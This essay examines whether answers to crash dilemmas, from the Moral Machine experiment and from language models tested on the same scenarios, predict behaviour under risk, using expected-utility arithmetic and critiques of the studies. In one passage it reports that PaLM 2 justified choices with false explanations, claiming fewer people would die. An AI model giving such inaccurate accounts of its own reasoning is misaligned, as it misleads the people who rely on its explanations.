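# Do answers to crash dilemmas predict how an AI system handles risk?

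## What a dilemma answer can and cannot say about risk

The trolley problem is a thought experiment about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several. Its best-known form goes back to Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one, and anyone on the track the tram takes will die. Foot assumed people would say without hesitation that the driver should steer for the one man. She asked why most of them would be appalled if a judge had an innocent man executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages. Her explanation was that the driver must injure somebody and should injure as few people as possible, whereas the judge would be injuring one man to help others, and the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to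 help. Foot also noted that the certainty in such examples is artificial, since in real life the lone workman might save himself, for instance by clinging to the tunnel wall until the tram had passed. She set this uncertainty aside because she wanted to know whether aiming at a death differs in itself from merely foreseeing one, and unequal odds would have made the two harder to compare.

Later writers applied the example to self-driving cars and kept the assumption that the outcomes are certain. In a forced-choice dilemma, the respondent must pick one of two bad outcomes. A crash dilemma is a forced-choice dilemma about whom a vehicle should hit when a collision is unavoidable. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) repeats a typical one, in which an automated car can either continue on its course and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its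 own passenger. Under Keeling's definition of these cases, the car knows what each action will lead to. The Moral Machine, a public website that collected people's answers to crash dilemmas from 2016 on, made the format famous, and researchers now put the same questions to language models.

A car on a real road cannot predict the outcome of each choice with certainty. Its sensors detect something that is probably a pedestrian, who will probably stop at the kerb and might survive being hit otherwise. For anyone who wants to know how a system will behave, the usefulness of a crash dilemma therefore depends on its predictive validity, which is how well a test result forecasts behaviour outside the test. If a person, a language model or a driving system chooses one death over five in a dilemma, what can we infer about how they will act when the deaths are only probable?

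### Risk, uncertainty and two kinds of probability

In decision theory, risk means that the possible outcomes have known or estimated probabilities, while uncertainty, in the strict sense, means that those probabilities are unknown. The distinction is commonly credited to the economist Frank Knight, and Rakow (2010), in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, traces it to a 1921 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), textbook devices such as fair dice are almost the only clear cases of known probabilities, so treating a practical decision as one under risk simplifies it. A driving system makes this simplification when it puts the chance of a fatal collision at 0.15, though a range of 0.1 to 0.4 might be more accurate.

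Expected deaths are the number of people exposed multiplied by each one's probability of dying. Ten people who each face a 2 percent chance of death make 0.2 expected deaths, and so does one person who faces a 20 percent chance. A lottery is an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a 50 percent chance of $100, a 20 percent chance of $200 and a 30 percent chance of $300. An 85 percent chance that nobody dies and a 15 percent chance that five people die is also a lottery. Utility is a number that represents how strongly a decision-maker prefers an outcome. Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, rates a lottery by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

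These are all outcome probabilities, which measure how likely an event in the world is, such as a pedestrian's death. Experiments on language models introduce a second, similar-looking number. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then usually drawing one of them. If a researcher asks it to answer A or B, it might give the token "A" a probability of 0.98, or answer A in 98 runs out of 100. This figure is a choice probability, which measures how regularly the model picks an option. We can't infer from it how likely the pedestrian is to die or what chance of five deaths the model would accept. A model with a choice probability of 0.98 for sparing the five could be very cautious about small risks to groups or not cautious at all.

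An experiment can show how the choice probability changes with the outcome probability. A researcher can raise the outcome probability in steps, record the choice probability at each step, and look for the point where the model switches from mostly picking one option to mostly picking the other. A crash dilemma gives only the reading where the outcome probability is 1.

### Three systems with the same answer

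Let d(n) be how bad a decision-maker considers n deaths to be, with d(0) = 0. Someone who chooses one death over five shows only that d(5) is greater than d(1). Now suppose one option has an uncertain outcome. One person stands in the car's lane, too close for the car to stop in time, and five people stand beside the road. If the car stays in its lane, the one person will certainly die. If it swerves, there is a probability p that all five die, and otherwise no one is harmed.

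A decision-maker who weighs outcomes by their probabilities gives staying a badness of d(1) and swerving a badness of p × d(5). The two are equal when p = d(1)/d(5), which is called the switching probability. The car swerves if p is below this value and stays, killing the one person, if p is above it. The dilemma answer establishes only that d(5) is larger than d(1), so the switching probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

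A counting system treats every death as equally bad, so d(n) = n and its switching probability is 1/5, or 0.20. A disaster-averse system with d(n) = n² has a switching probability of 1/25, or 0.04. At p = 0.15, the counting system compares 0.75 expected deaths with 1 and swerves, while the disaster-averse system compares 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 with 1 and stays. The error could also go in the other direction. If each further death counted for less than the one before, with d(n) = √n, the switching probability would be about 0.45.

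A third design, a braking system, brakes as hard as it can in its own lane, whoever is standing there, and does no such arithmetic. In the layout just described, it hits the one person, so its answer to the crash dilemma is the same as the other two designs'.

| Chance that swerving kills five | Counting system | Disaster-averse system | Braking system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the crash dilemma) | stays | stays | stays |
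| 0.50 | stays | stays | stays |
| 0.15 | swerves | stays | stays |
| 0.02 | swerves | swerves | stays |

The braking system has no switching probability. If the positions are swapped, so that the five people stand in the lane and the one stands beside the road, it hits the five even when every outcome is certain. A tester who had tried only the first layout would have wrongly concluded that the system takes the number of people into account.

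More questions of the same type would not help much. A tester could set one death against two, two against three, and so on up to a hundred, and would have a complete ranking but still not know how many times worse one outcome is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example to show why choices between gambles require utilities and not just a ranking. One even gamble is between outcomes labelled 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes labelled 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3. To measure distances between outcomes, Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed asking which lottery between the best and the worst outcome a person finds exactly as good as the one in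 the middle. The switching probability applies this method to deaths, with no deaths as the best outcome, five as the worst, and one certain death in between. Researchers can also estimate utilities from many repeated choices between lotteries, but the chances still have to vary.

Safety regulators do something similar to squaring the number of deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, describes the Dutch criterion for hazardous installations, under which the yearly probability of an accident with n or more deaths should not exceed one in a thousand divided by n². The limit is 1 in 100,000 for ten or more deaths and 1 in 10 million for a hundred or more. The parallel is loose, because the criterion caps the chance of *at least* n deaths at one facility and does not rank two ways of crashing. Simply adding deaths has awkward results too, because it favours a 1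 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die over a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the criticisms of expected utility, since it rules out a common form of caution about large disasters.

Experiments have given mixed results on which curve ordinary people follow. *Equity and Public Risk*, a technical note in an operations research journal, compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N with an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. Expected deaths are the same, but the independent risks sometimes kill several people at once. A majority preferred the certain death, which the note calls "catastrophe aversion". Later evidence on social risks leans against such an aversion, so we can't assume either curve for a respondent whose only recorded answer is "spare the five".

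If, under strict uncertainty, the chance that swerving kills five is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.4, the disaster-averse system still stays in its lane, because even 0.1 is above its switching probability of 0.04. The counting system's switching probability of 0.20 falls inside the range, so whether it swerves depends on its rule for handling ranges, such as taking the middle or assuming the highest probability. A crash dilemma with certain outcomes cannot reveal that rule either.

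### Where the answer does carry over

A dilemma answer predicts some choices under risk. If both crashes are equally likely to kill, the probability multiplies both sides alike, so a decision-maker who spares the five when death is certain will also spare them when its probability is 0.5 or 0.01. The same holds if the larger group also faces the higher chance of death. This answer fails to predict the choice only when the larger group faces the smaller chance. The rare answer, preferring five deaths to one, is more informative in that case. A decision-maker who gives it and weighs outcomes by probability has d(5) smaller than d(1), and so will run the risk to the five at every value of p.

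Philosophers have debated the related question of whether trolley cases can guide the design of automated vehicles. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids find important differences between accident algorithms and the trolley problem. In a passage that Keeling quotes, they call reasoning about risks "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes". Keeling replies with the standard model of choice under risk, in which one function assigns a value to each outcome and another assigns a degree of belief to each way the world might be. On this view, trolley cases bear only on the value function. They help to establish which properties of an outcome matter, such as whether the car kills someone or lets someone die, and those properties matter whether or not the outcome is certain. The value function has to be settled before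 it is useful to compute expected utility.

This argument is a persuasive defence of trolley cases in ethics, because a property that counts when an outcome is certain ought to count when its probability is 0.15. But to predict how a system handles risk, Keeling's value function has to assign numbers that show how much worse one outcome is than another, and a crash dilemma reveals only how the system ranks the outcomes.

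Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, rejects the division of labour and recommends something very close to the braking system. If the obstacles are within the car's stopping distance, any swerve must be sharp for the speed, and a sharp swerve risks loss of control. The car is also unlikely to have the detailed information about its surroundings needed to show that swerving is worth that risk. Braking in a straight line is therefore always the least risky course, at least where no second vehicle is involved. A choice between two crashes that looks like a dilemma when both are certain may not be one when braking leads to a controlled harm and swerving to an open-ended danger. Dilemma answers could partly describe the value function of a car built on Keeling's model, but a car built to Davnall's recommendation has no value function for them to describe.

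### What prediction would need

Dilemma answers can predict how an AI system will act under risk only if the answers are stable, the system's choices between certain outcomes predict its choices between probable ones, and its stated choices predict its actions.

How stable answers are depends partly on what they measure. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews research that splits responses to dilemmas into sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction. A person who refuses to divert the trolley may be following the norm against killing or may simply dislike intervening, and one answer is not enough to tell which. When American online workers took a full set of dilemmas twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.81 for consequences and 0.84 for norms, but at only 0.41 for inaction (1 would be perfect agreement). People's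 moral leanings can therefore be steady enough to support a forecast if the tester asks many questions.

To predict choices about probable outcomes from choices about certain ones, the tester must know the ratio d(1)/d(5) and how the decision-maker treats probabilities. Some theories of choice, such as prospect theory, replace the stated probability with a decision weight. A counting system that treated 0.15 as 0.25 would stay in its lane, even though its view of deaths had not changed. Among the variables that Gawronski and Ng reviewed, uncertainty about outcomes had by far the largest effect on sensitivity to consequences. They suggest that people weigh both the value of an outcome and its likelihood, which fits the arithmetic above. But the effect is so large that it is unsafe to apply a score from cases with certain outcomes, unchanged, to cases with uncertain ones.

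Evidence is mixed on whether people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict how they act. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, participants had to give an electric shock to one mouse or let five others receive it, not knowing that the shock was bogus. Their hypothetical answers did not predict what they did, though they did predict thoughts and feelings about the decision. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* used real shocks and human volunteers. Its 794 participants could let two people receive a painful shock or direct it to a third, and their hypothetical answers moderately predicted the choice. The social psychologist Dries Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, an account of that experiment for general readers. About a third of participants reversed their decision when they faced the same choice again, mostly to spread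 the pain fairly, and the first decision did not predict the second. Participants in all of these experiments were told what each option would do, so even the favourable result does not show whether hypothetical answers predict how people act when outcomes are uncertain.

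## The Moral Machine experiment and its critics

The largest collection of answers to crash dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine, which opened in June 2016 and had gathered 39.61 million decisions by the time Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). They wanted to know how citizens would like self-driving cars to behave in unavoidable accidents, so that carmakers and lawmakers could take those wishes into account. They did not set out to predict what any person or machine would do. Tests that put the same questions to AI systems have the limits of the original design.

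### How the site worked

In every dilemma, the brakes of a self-driving car suddenly fail. One picture shows what happens if the car stays on course and another shows what happens if it swerves, with a skull for each character who dies. The visitor is asked "What should the self-driving car do?" and chooses one of the two. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. A written description of the victims appears only if the visitor presses a button.

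The software drew between one and five characters for each side from a set of twenty, including a baby in a stroller, a doctor, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session had thirteen dilemmas. Twelve of them tested species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each attribute. An age dilemma, for instance, set younger characters against the same number of older ones, and a number dilemma set a group against an identical group with extra members. The software also varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The thirteenth was entirely random. Even without the random ones, there were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

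About 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories took part, in ten languages. They were volunteers who came across a popular website, and those who filled in its optional survey were mostly men, college-educated and in their twenties and thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census figures for age, gender, income and education, the strongest preferences barely changed. They also found similar results on phones and computers, and for dilemmas at every position in the session. These checks are good evidence that the answers are stable, but none of them involved comparing answers with what respondents later did.

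### The average marginal component effect

The study reports the result for each attribute as an average marginal component effect, which is the average change in a group's chance of being spared when that attribute changes. Suppose 200 people each answer one dilemma between a young group and an elderly group. The young group is in the car's lane for 100 of them, and the elderly group is in the car's lane for the other 100.

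| Where the group stands | Young group spared | Elderly group spared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the car's lane | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Outside the lane | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |

Being young raises a group's chance of survival by 0.50 in either position, so the average effect of age is 0.50. In the same 200 answers, groups outside the lane, which survive if the car stays on course, survive 110 times and groups in the lane survive 90 times, so the effect of inaction is 0.10. Because the Moral Machine assigned attributes at random, its makers could estimate all nine effects this way from one set of answers.

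*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the worldwide figures. The last column converts each effect into the approximate share of answers on the favoured side. The conversion works because each effect compares two opposed groups, whose chances of survival add up to 1.

| Preference | Effect | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
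| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Young over elderly | 0.49 | 75% |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

An effect of 0.51 is a difference between two choice probabilities, so it doesn't measure how much worse people considered the deaths of the larger group to be. Very different populations could also produce the same effect. It would be 0.51 if everyone spared the larger group about three times out of four, or if 51 percent of people always spared the larger group and the rest ignored numbers. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have followed simple rules, such as always letting the car continue straight ahead. Such a respondent resembles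 the braking system described earlier and would have no switching probability, yet the published average combines these answers with those of people who weighed the deaths.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories under French influence.

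The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also showed a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women and for fit characters. All three clusters favoured pedestrians over passengers, and lawful over unlawful pedestrians, about equally. These comparisons use standardised scores, which measure how far a country lies from the average country, so a low score for sparing the young in the Eastern cluster doesn't mean that people there preferred to spare the old.

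Differences between countries' answers were correlated with culture and economic inequality. Across 72 countries, cultural distance from the United States, measured by the World Values Survey, had a correlation of 0.49 with how much people's Moral Machine answers differed from Americans'. People in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for sparing the larger group, and people in economically unequal countries distinguished more sharply between high-status and low-status characters. Personal characteristics mattered less. Among the 492,921 respondents whose survey answers the study used, dividing people by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences.

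The answers follow cultural lines, so they are hard to dismiss as random clicking. But we cannot tell from national averages how well a respondent's answers would predict their own behaviour.

### What the dilemmas leave out

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their main omission is uncertainty. In their dilemmas, the car identifies every character and foresees every death "with 100% certainty", which they call "technologically unrealistic" but necessary to keep the project manageable. They also note that cases where harm is possible but not inevitable are more common, and that a car must then decide how to divide the risk. The website had symbols for an injury and for an unknown fate, but only in a separate mode where visitors designed their own dilemmas.

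The scenarios also offer no way to lower the chance of a crash. The brakes have failed, so the car can't slow down, and the visitor can't choose a car that was driving more cautiously beforehand. Braking hard in a straight line, which Davnall considers the least risky course, is never available.

Criticism of this kind predates the published results. In 2016 the transport researcher Noah Goodall called for a change of approach in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. Goodall accepted that hard choices sometimes arise. Keeling retells an example from Goodall's earlier work, in which a bus swerves into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can brake and collide with the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. To choose well, it would have to estimate how likely each collision is to injure or kill, whereas a Moral Machine dilemma would have supplied that information.

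Dewitt and colleagues objected to the use of the results in policy in a 2019 letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. Awad and colleagues had already advised policymakers not to treat data from a self-selected sample as the final word. Schuessler has since devoted a paper to *The probability problems of the Moral Machine Experiment*.

The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* describes a car that must either crash, killing its elderly passenger, or veer aside and kill an infant. The Moral Machine's results can be used to predict that most people will choose to spare the infant, but not how strong that preference is. Suppose that veering has a 10 percent chance of killing the infant, while crashing has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger. A person who weighs outcomes by their probabilities will choose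 to veer unless they consider the infant's death more than five times as bad as the passenger's.

Two countries could both have an average marginal component effect of 0.50 for sparing the young, because three-quarters of people in each spare the young when either choice means a certain death. The majority in the first country might consider a child's death slightly worse than an old person's, and the majority in the second might consider it ten times worse. If veering carried a 10 percent chance of killing a child and staying on course a 50 percent chance of killing an old person, almost everyone in the first country would veer, but three-quarters of people in the second would not.

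Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, criticise the choice of dilemmas. The published results do not cover the well-known case where the only way to stop a trolley is to push a large man in front of it, which most people consider wrong, or a choice between one's own children and five strangers. The website did offer the large man case, but in a separate mode whose answers Awad and colleagues left out of their study. Furey and Hill argue that the project therefore brings out the wish to save as many lives as possible and hides other moral convictions. They add that few real accidents resemble these dilemmas, and that the publicity may put people off a technology that would save lives. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* similarly argues that other design choices in autonomous cars matter far more morally.

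Furey and Hill give an example that depends on risk. A car that cannot stop will hit a vehicle whose passenger has no seat belt on, unless it swerves into one whose passenger is belted. The belted passenger is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises expected deaths should swerve. Furey and Hill find this immoral because they think it matters whether a car's behaviour discourages recklessness. The conflict disappears if either passenger would certainly die when hit, because the seat belt then makes no difference. When outcomes are uncertain, it can therefore matter morally why one person's risk is lower than another's, which a crash dilemma with certain deaths would not reveal.

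Furey and Hill's complaint that the project did not control for the order of its dilemmas is less convincing, because the software shuffled them and Awad and colleagues found only small differences between results from the first dilemma and the thirteenth. Their criticism that the pictures were ambiguous is stronger. When one of them asked relatives to try the site, some thought a figure with a medical symbol was a doctor and others thought it was a patient. Awad and colleagues also found larger effects among visitors who had opened the written descriptions, which suggests that unclear pictures weakened the measured effects.

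Defenders of the Moral Machine often say it was only meant to start a conversation. Furey and Hill reply that members of the project also used answers from 1.3 million people to build an algorithm that decides new dilemmas. The algorithm models people's preferences and combines them into a choice. If it learns only from cases where death is certain, its data contain no evidence of how people would weigh a likely death against an unlikely one.

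### Would people rather treat everyone equally?

A respondent who thinks cars should ignore age or gender cannot say so in the Moral Machine. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this shaped the results. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. About half had to pick one of two groups to save, and the others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

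When people had to choose whom to save, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results, but adding a third option, equal treatment, changed most of them. The share who saved women over men was 87.7 percent in the forced choice, but 97.9 percent chose to treat them equally when they could. With that option, support for saving children over elderly people fell from 96.1 to 22.2 percent, and support for saving the larger group fell from 99.6 to 60 percent.

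In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. The equality option might have seemed less attractive if it had been worded as an instruction to kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. They also argued that people who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it in their own answers. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. They further noted that their method measures how much each attribute matters when it competes with others, whereas Bigman and Gray asked about one attribute at a time.

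The reply also reported new data from sliders that visitors could set after a session, one for each of the nine attributes, with the middle of the scale meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and lawful pedestrians remained strong. The middle was the most common setting for gender, fitness, inaction and the choice between pedestrians and passengers. The results of the two methods clearly differed only on social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider.

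The evidence on both sides has weaknesses. Bigman and Gray had anticipated the problem with the wording and run a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For gender, 92.6 percent still chose equal treatment, but the share for age fell to 61.1 percent, and 81.6 percent now wanted to save the larger group. The sliders started at a position estimated from the visitor's own earlier answers, and Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that people were reluctant to contradict themselves.

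The phrase "treat equally" is also vague. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should not influence the decision. Because impartiality does not determine what the car should do, the researchers gave 102 people three versions of the third, impartial option, in which the car could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose the impartial option 68 percent of the time overall. It was most popular when it meant staying on course (76 percent), followed by random choice (67 percent) and alternation (61 percent). Age was again an exception, since only 41 percent chose impartiality between a child and an elderly person.

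These experiments are an easier test of prediction than real driving, because they change only the list of answers and leave the deaths certain. Even so, people's forced answers about gender don't predict what they choose when the list changes. Their preference for saving the larger group changes much less, so it is a more promising basis for a forecast. Choosing at random also brings probability back into the dilemma, because it gives each possible victim an equal chance of dying. Someone who wants to share risk this way can't say so when the only options are one certain death or another.

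### Small risks over many cars

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, three of the scientists behind the Moral Machine, answer the criticism that real cars hardly ever face such choices by arguing that ordinary driving contains the same trade-offs, spread over many journeys. When a car passes a cyclist, the safest position for the cyclist may not be the safest for the passenger. Shariff told Inside Science that the car's exact position will usually seem to raise no ethical dilemma, but that over millions or billions of such situations, "either more cyclists will die, or more passengers will die". Shariff and colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem.

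Suppose each time a car passes a cyclist in one lane position, there is a 3 in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist and a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the passenger. If the car keeps further away, the chances are 1 in 100 million for the cyclist and 2 in 100 million for the passenger. Over a billion passes, about 30 cyclists and 10 passengers die with the first position, and about 10 cyclists and 20 passengers die with the second. Whoever sets the lane position for the whole fleet is in effect choosing between these totals, even if nobody faces a crash dilemma on the road.

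This is a good answer to the claim that the dilemmas are irrelevant, and it also gives some support to the view that they predict how a system handles risk. The second position saves 20 cyclists, but 10 more passengers die. A person who would sacrifice one passenger to save two cyclists in a crash dilemma should prefer it, provided that they count every death equally. As we saw, that assumption is doubtful when five people may die in one crash, but it is more plausible when the deaths happen in separate crashes. Some of the Moral Machine's number dilemmas did put the smaller group in the car and the larger one on the crossing, so its data might show how many pedestrians must be saved before people would sacrifice a passenger. The published effect of 0.10 for pedestrians over passengers does not show this, because it is an average over all kinds of groups.

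The forecast also assumes that the decision-maker thinks about the whole fleet. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) objects that the experiment turns answers about what an individual driver ought to do into a rule for all autonomous vehicles. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) also criticises the project for keeping the perspective of a single car. When outcomes are uncertain, considering the whole fleet instead of one car can reverse a decision.

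In the earlier choice between one certain death and a 15 percent chance of five deaths, the disaster-averse system stays in its lane and kills the one person. A designer might instead have to set a rule for 1,000 such incidents. Staying in the lane would kill 1,000 people, while swerving would kill about 750, in roughly 150 crashes. A designer who wants to minimize total deaths will make the cars swerve, even if that designer would have stayed in the lane when driving. A designer who regards each crash with five deaths as a separate disaster may still prefer to stay. Both designers would spare the five if the deaths were certain, so their answer to the dilemma does not predict which rule they would choose.

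A car or a language model that makes one decision at a time may never take total deaths into account. Its choices still add up to a pattern of deaths across the fleet, but we can't learn that pattern from its answer to a crash dilemma unless the same preferences guide its small decisions.

### Idealised cases and real behaviour

Keeling's defence does not depend on crash dilemmas happening, even in this statistical form. Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law is a good approximation for many real gases. Similarly, an artificial dilemma can isolate one moral reason from the many mixed together in real accidents.

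In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. An automated car can brake, and the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving the crowd. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would be obliged to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, and concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters. This conclusion does not depend on how often such accidents happen.

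Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair discuss a related defence. Even if an answer to one unrealistic dilemma means little, a difference in people's answers when a single feature changes can be informative. The average marginal component effect measures such contrasts. These contrasts support the modest forecast that if group size changes a respondent's answer when deaths are certain, it will probably also matter to them when deaths are only likely. They don't show how large a difference in risk would outweigh group size.

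Some philosophers have used trolley cases to write algorithms that tell a car what to do in a collision. Keeling does not defend this use and accepts that the objection to it is decisive. The algorithms assume that the car knows how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive, and they rely on explicit rules that fit poorly with how engineers build such systems. Keeling instead wants the dilemmas to help engineers, philosophers and others work out which considerations matter when they design a car. That is a reasonable use in ethics, but it does not establish a link between a system's answer to a dilemma and its behaviour on the road.

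Scientists can use the ideal gas law to make predictions because they have measured real gases and know roughly when the law fails, for instance at very high pressure. This comparison suggests that to use crash dilemmas to predict decisions about risk, researchers would have to give the same respondents choices in which the deaths are only probable, and measure how far their decisions differ from their answers about certain deaths.

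## Language models answering the same dilemmas

The Moral Machine showed its visitors pictures, but language models in 2023 mostly took text as input. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) therefore wrote a program that generated 50,000 crash dilemmas by the Moral Machine's rules and described each one in words. For example, the dilemma between three elderly people crossing against the signal and the three people in the car became two short paragraphs labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Each paragraph states what the car does, who dies and who is spared, and the model has to choose which case is better for autonomous driving.

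Takemoto tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, PaLM 2 from Google and a small version of Llama 2 from Meta. The first three chose an option at least 95 percent of the time, and the small Llama 2 did so about 80 percent of the time. Takemoto left out a larger version of Llama 2 because it almost never chose. Like people, most of the models favored sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but GPT-4's preferences were stronger than people's.

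PaLM 2 slightly favored saving the smaller group. When Takemoto prompted it to explain such choices, its answer was often that fewer people would die, which was false. It gave the same reason for sparing unfit people over fit ones, although the two groups were equally large. Anyone using these explanations to predict PaLM 2's next answer would have expected it to save the larger group.

### Fifty-two models

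Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) extended the test to 52 models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, adding newer versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and several others. Each model answered between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas. For each model, the researchers calculated the average marginal component effect of all nine attributes, then measured the distance from the human effects by squaring the nine differences, adding them up and taking the square root. A model that differed from people by 0.2 on every attribute would have a distance of 0.6.

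| Model | Distance from human results |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 0.6 |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.0 |

Among the open models, whose sizes are public, larger ones tended to give answers closer to people's. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. The rank correlation between size and distance from people's answers was -0.54, where -1 would mean that every larger model was closer than every smaller one. Open models with more than 10 billion parameters had a median distance of 0.9, the same as the proprietary models. There were exceptions, such as a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters that was closer to people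 than the version with 3 billion.

Newer versions were not reliably closer. Claude Sonnet's distance fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions 3 and 3.5, but the smallest Gemma model's rose from 1.1 to 1.2 and then to 2.0 over two updates. Some individual preferences changed greatly. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favoured lawful pedestrians over unlawful ones, with an effect of 0.7, but later versions hardly distinguished them. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash spared passengers over pedestrians about 85 percent of the time (an effect of -0.7), while the next version spared the pedestrians about 85 percent of the time (an effect of 0.7). A forecast based on one version can therefore fail for the next, even if the two share a name.

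The distance is a poor guide to how a model will choose. A model that answered at random would have nine effects of zero and a distance of about 1.1 from the worldwide human figures, which is closer than Claude 3 Opus. A model that always sided with the human majority on species, number, age, status, fitness and gender would have a distance of at least 1.6, which is farther than nearly all the models in the study. The human figures average over millions of people who disagree, so a model whose answers are as divided as the public's gets a lower distance than one that reliably gives the most popular answer.

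Models may also seem to exaggerate human preferences because a single model is being compared with the average of many people. GPT-4's effects for sparing humans and larger groups were above 0.9, against 0.5 to 0.6 for people, which means it made these choices at least 95 percent of the time. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto think such preferences look too rigid for real traffic, but a person who always spared the larger group would look just as extreme compared with the human average. Consistent answers are more useful for prediction than divided ones, provided they are consistent for the right reason.

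### Labels and layout

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's experiment on the small Llama 2 model and got almost identical results. When they relabeled the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's preferences reversed. With the new labels, it almost always chose (B) or failed to give a valid answer.

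This model always picked the same label, but it seemed to have moral preferences because Takemoto's program had distributed the victims unevenly between the labels. "Case 1" favoured the larger group in three-quarters of the dilemmas about group size. From Oh and Demberg's counts, a model that answered "Case 1" every time would have an effect of 0.50 for sparing the larger group, close to the human figure of 0.51. In dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, one label always stood for the passengers and the other for the pedestrians. The study of 52 models used the same method, so the reversal in Gemini 1.5 Flash could be just a switch in which label it favoured.

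Oh and Demberg corrected the program and tested a wider range of models. One version of OLMo, an open model, still chose "Case 2" 99 percent of the time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chose between the two labels more evenly and had clear preferences on several attributes.

Next, the researchers presented each dilemma to four open models in 16 forms with the same meaning. They swapped the labels, swapped the descriptions, changed the punctuation between sections, or turned the instruction into a question. The large Llama 3.1 model gave the same answer to all 16 forms in 12.61 percent of dilemmas. The three smaller models did so in at most 1.28 percent.

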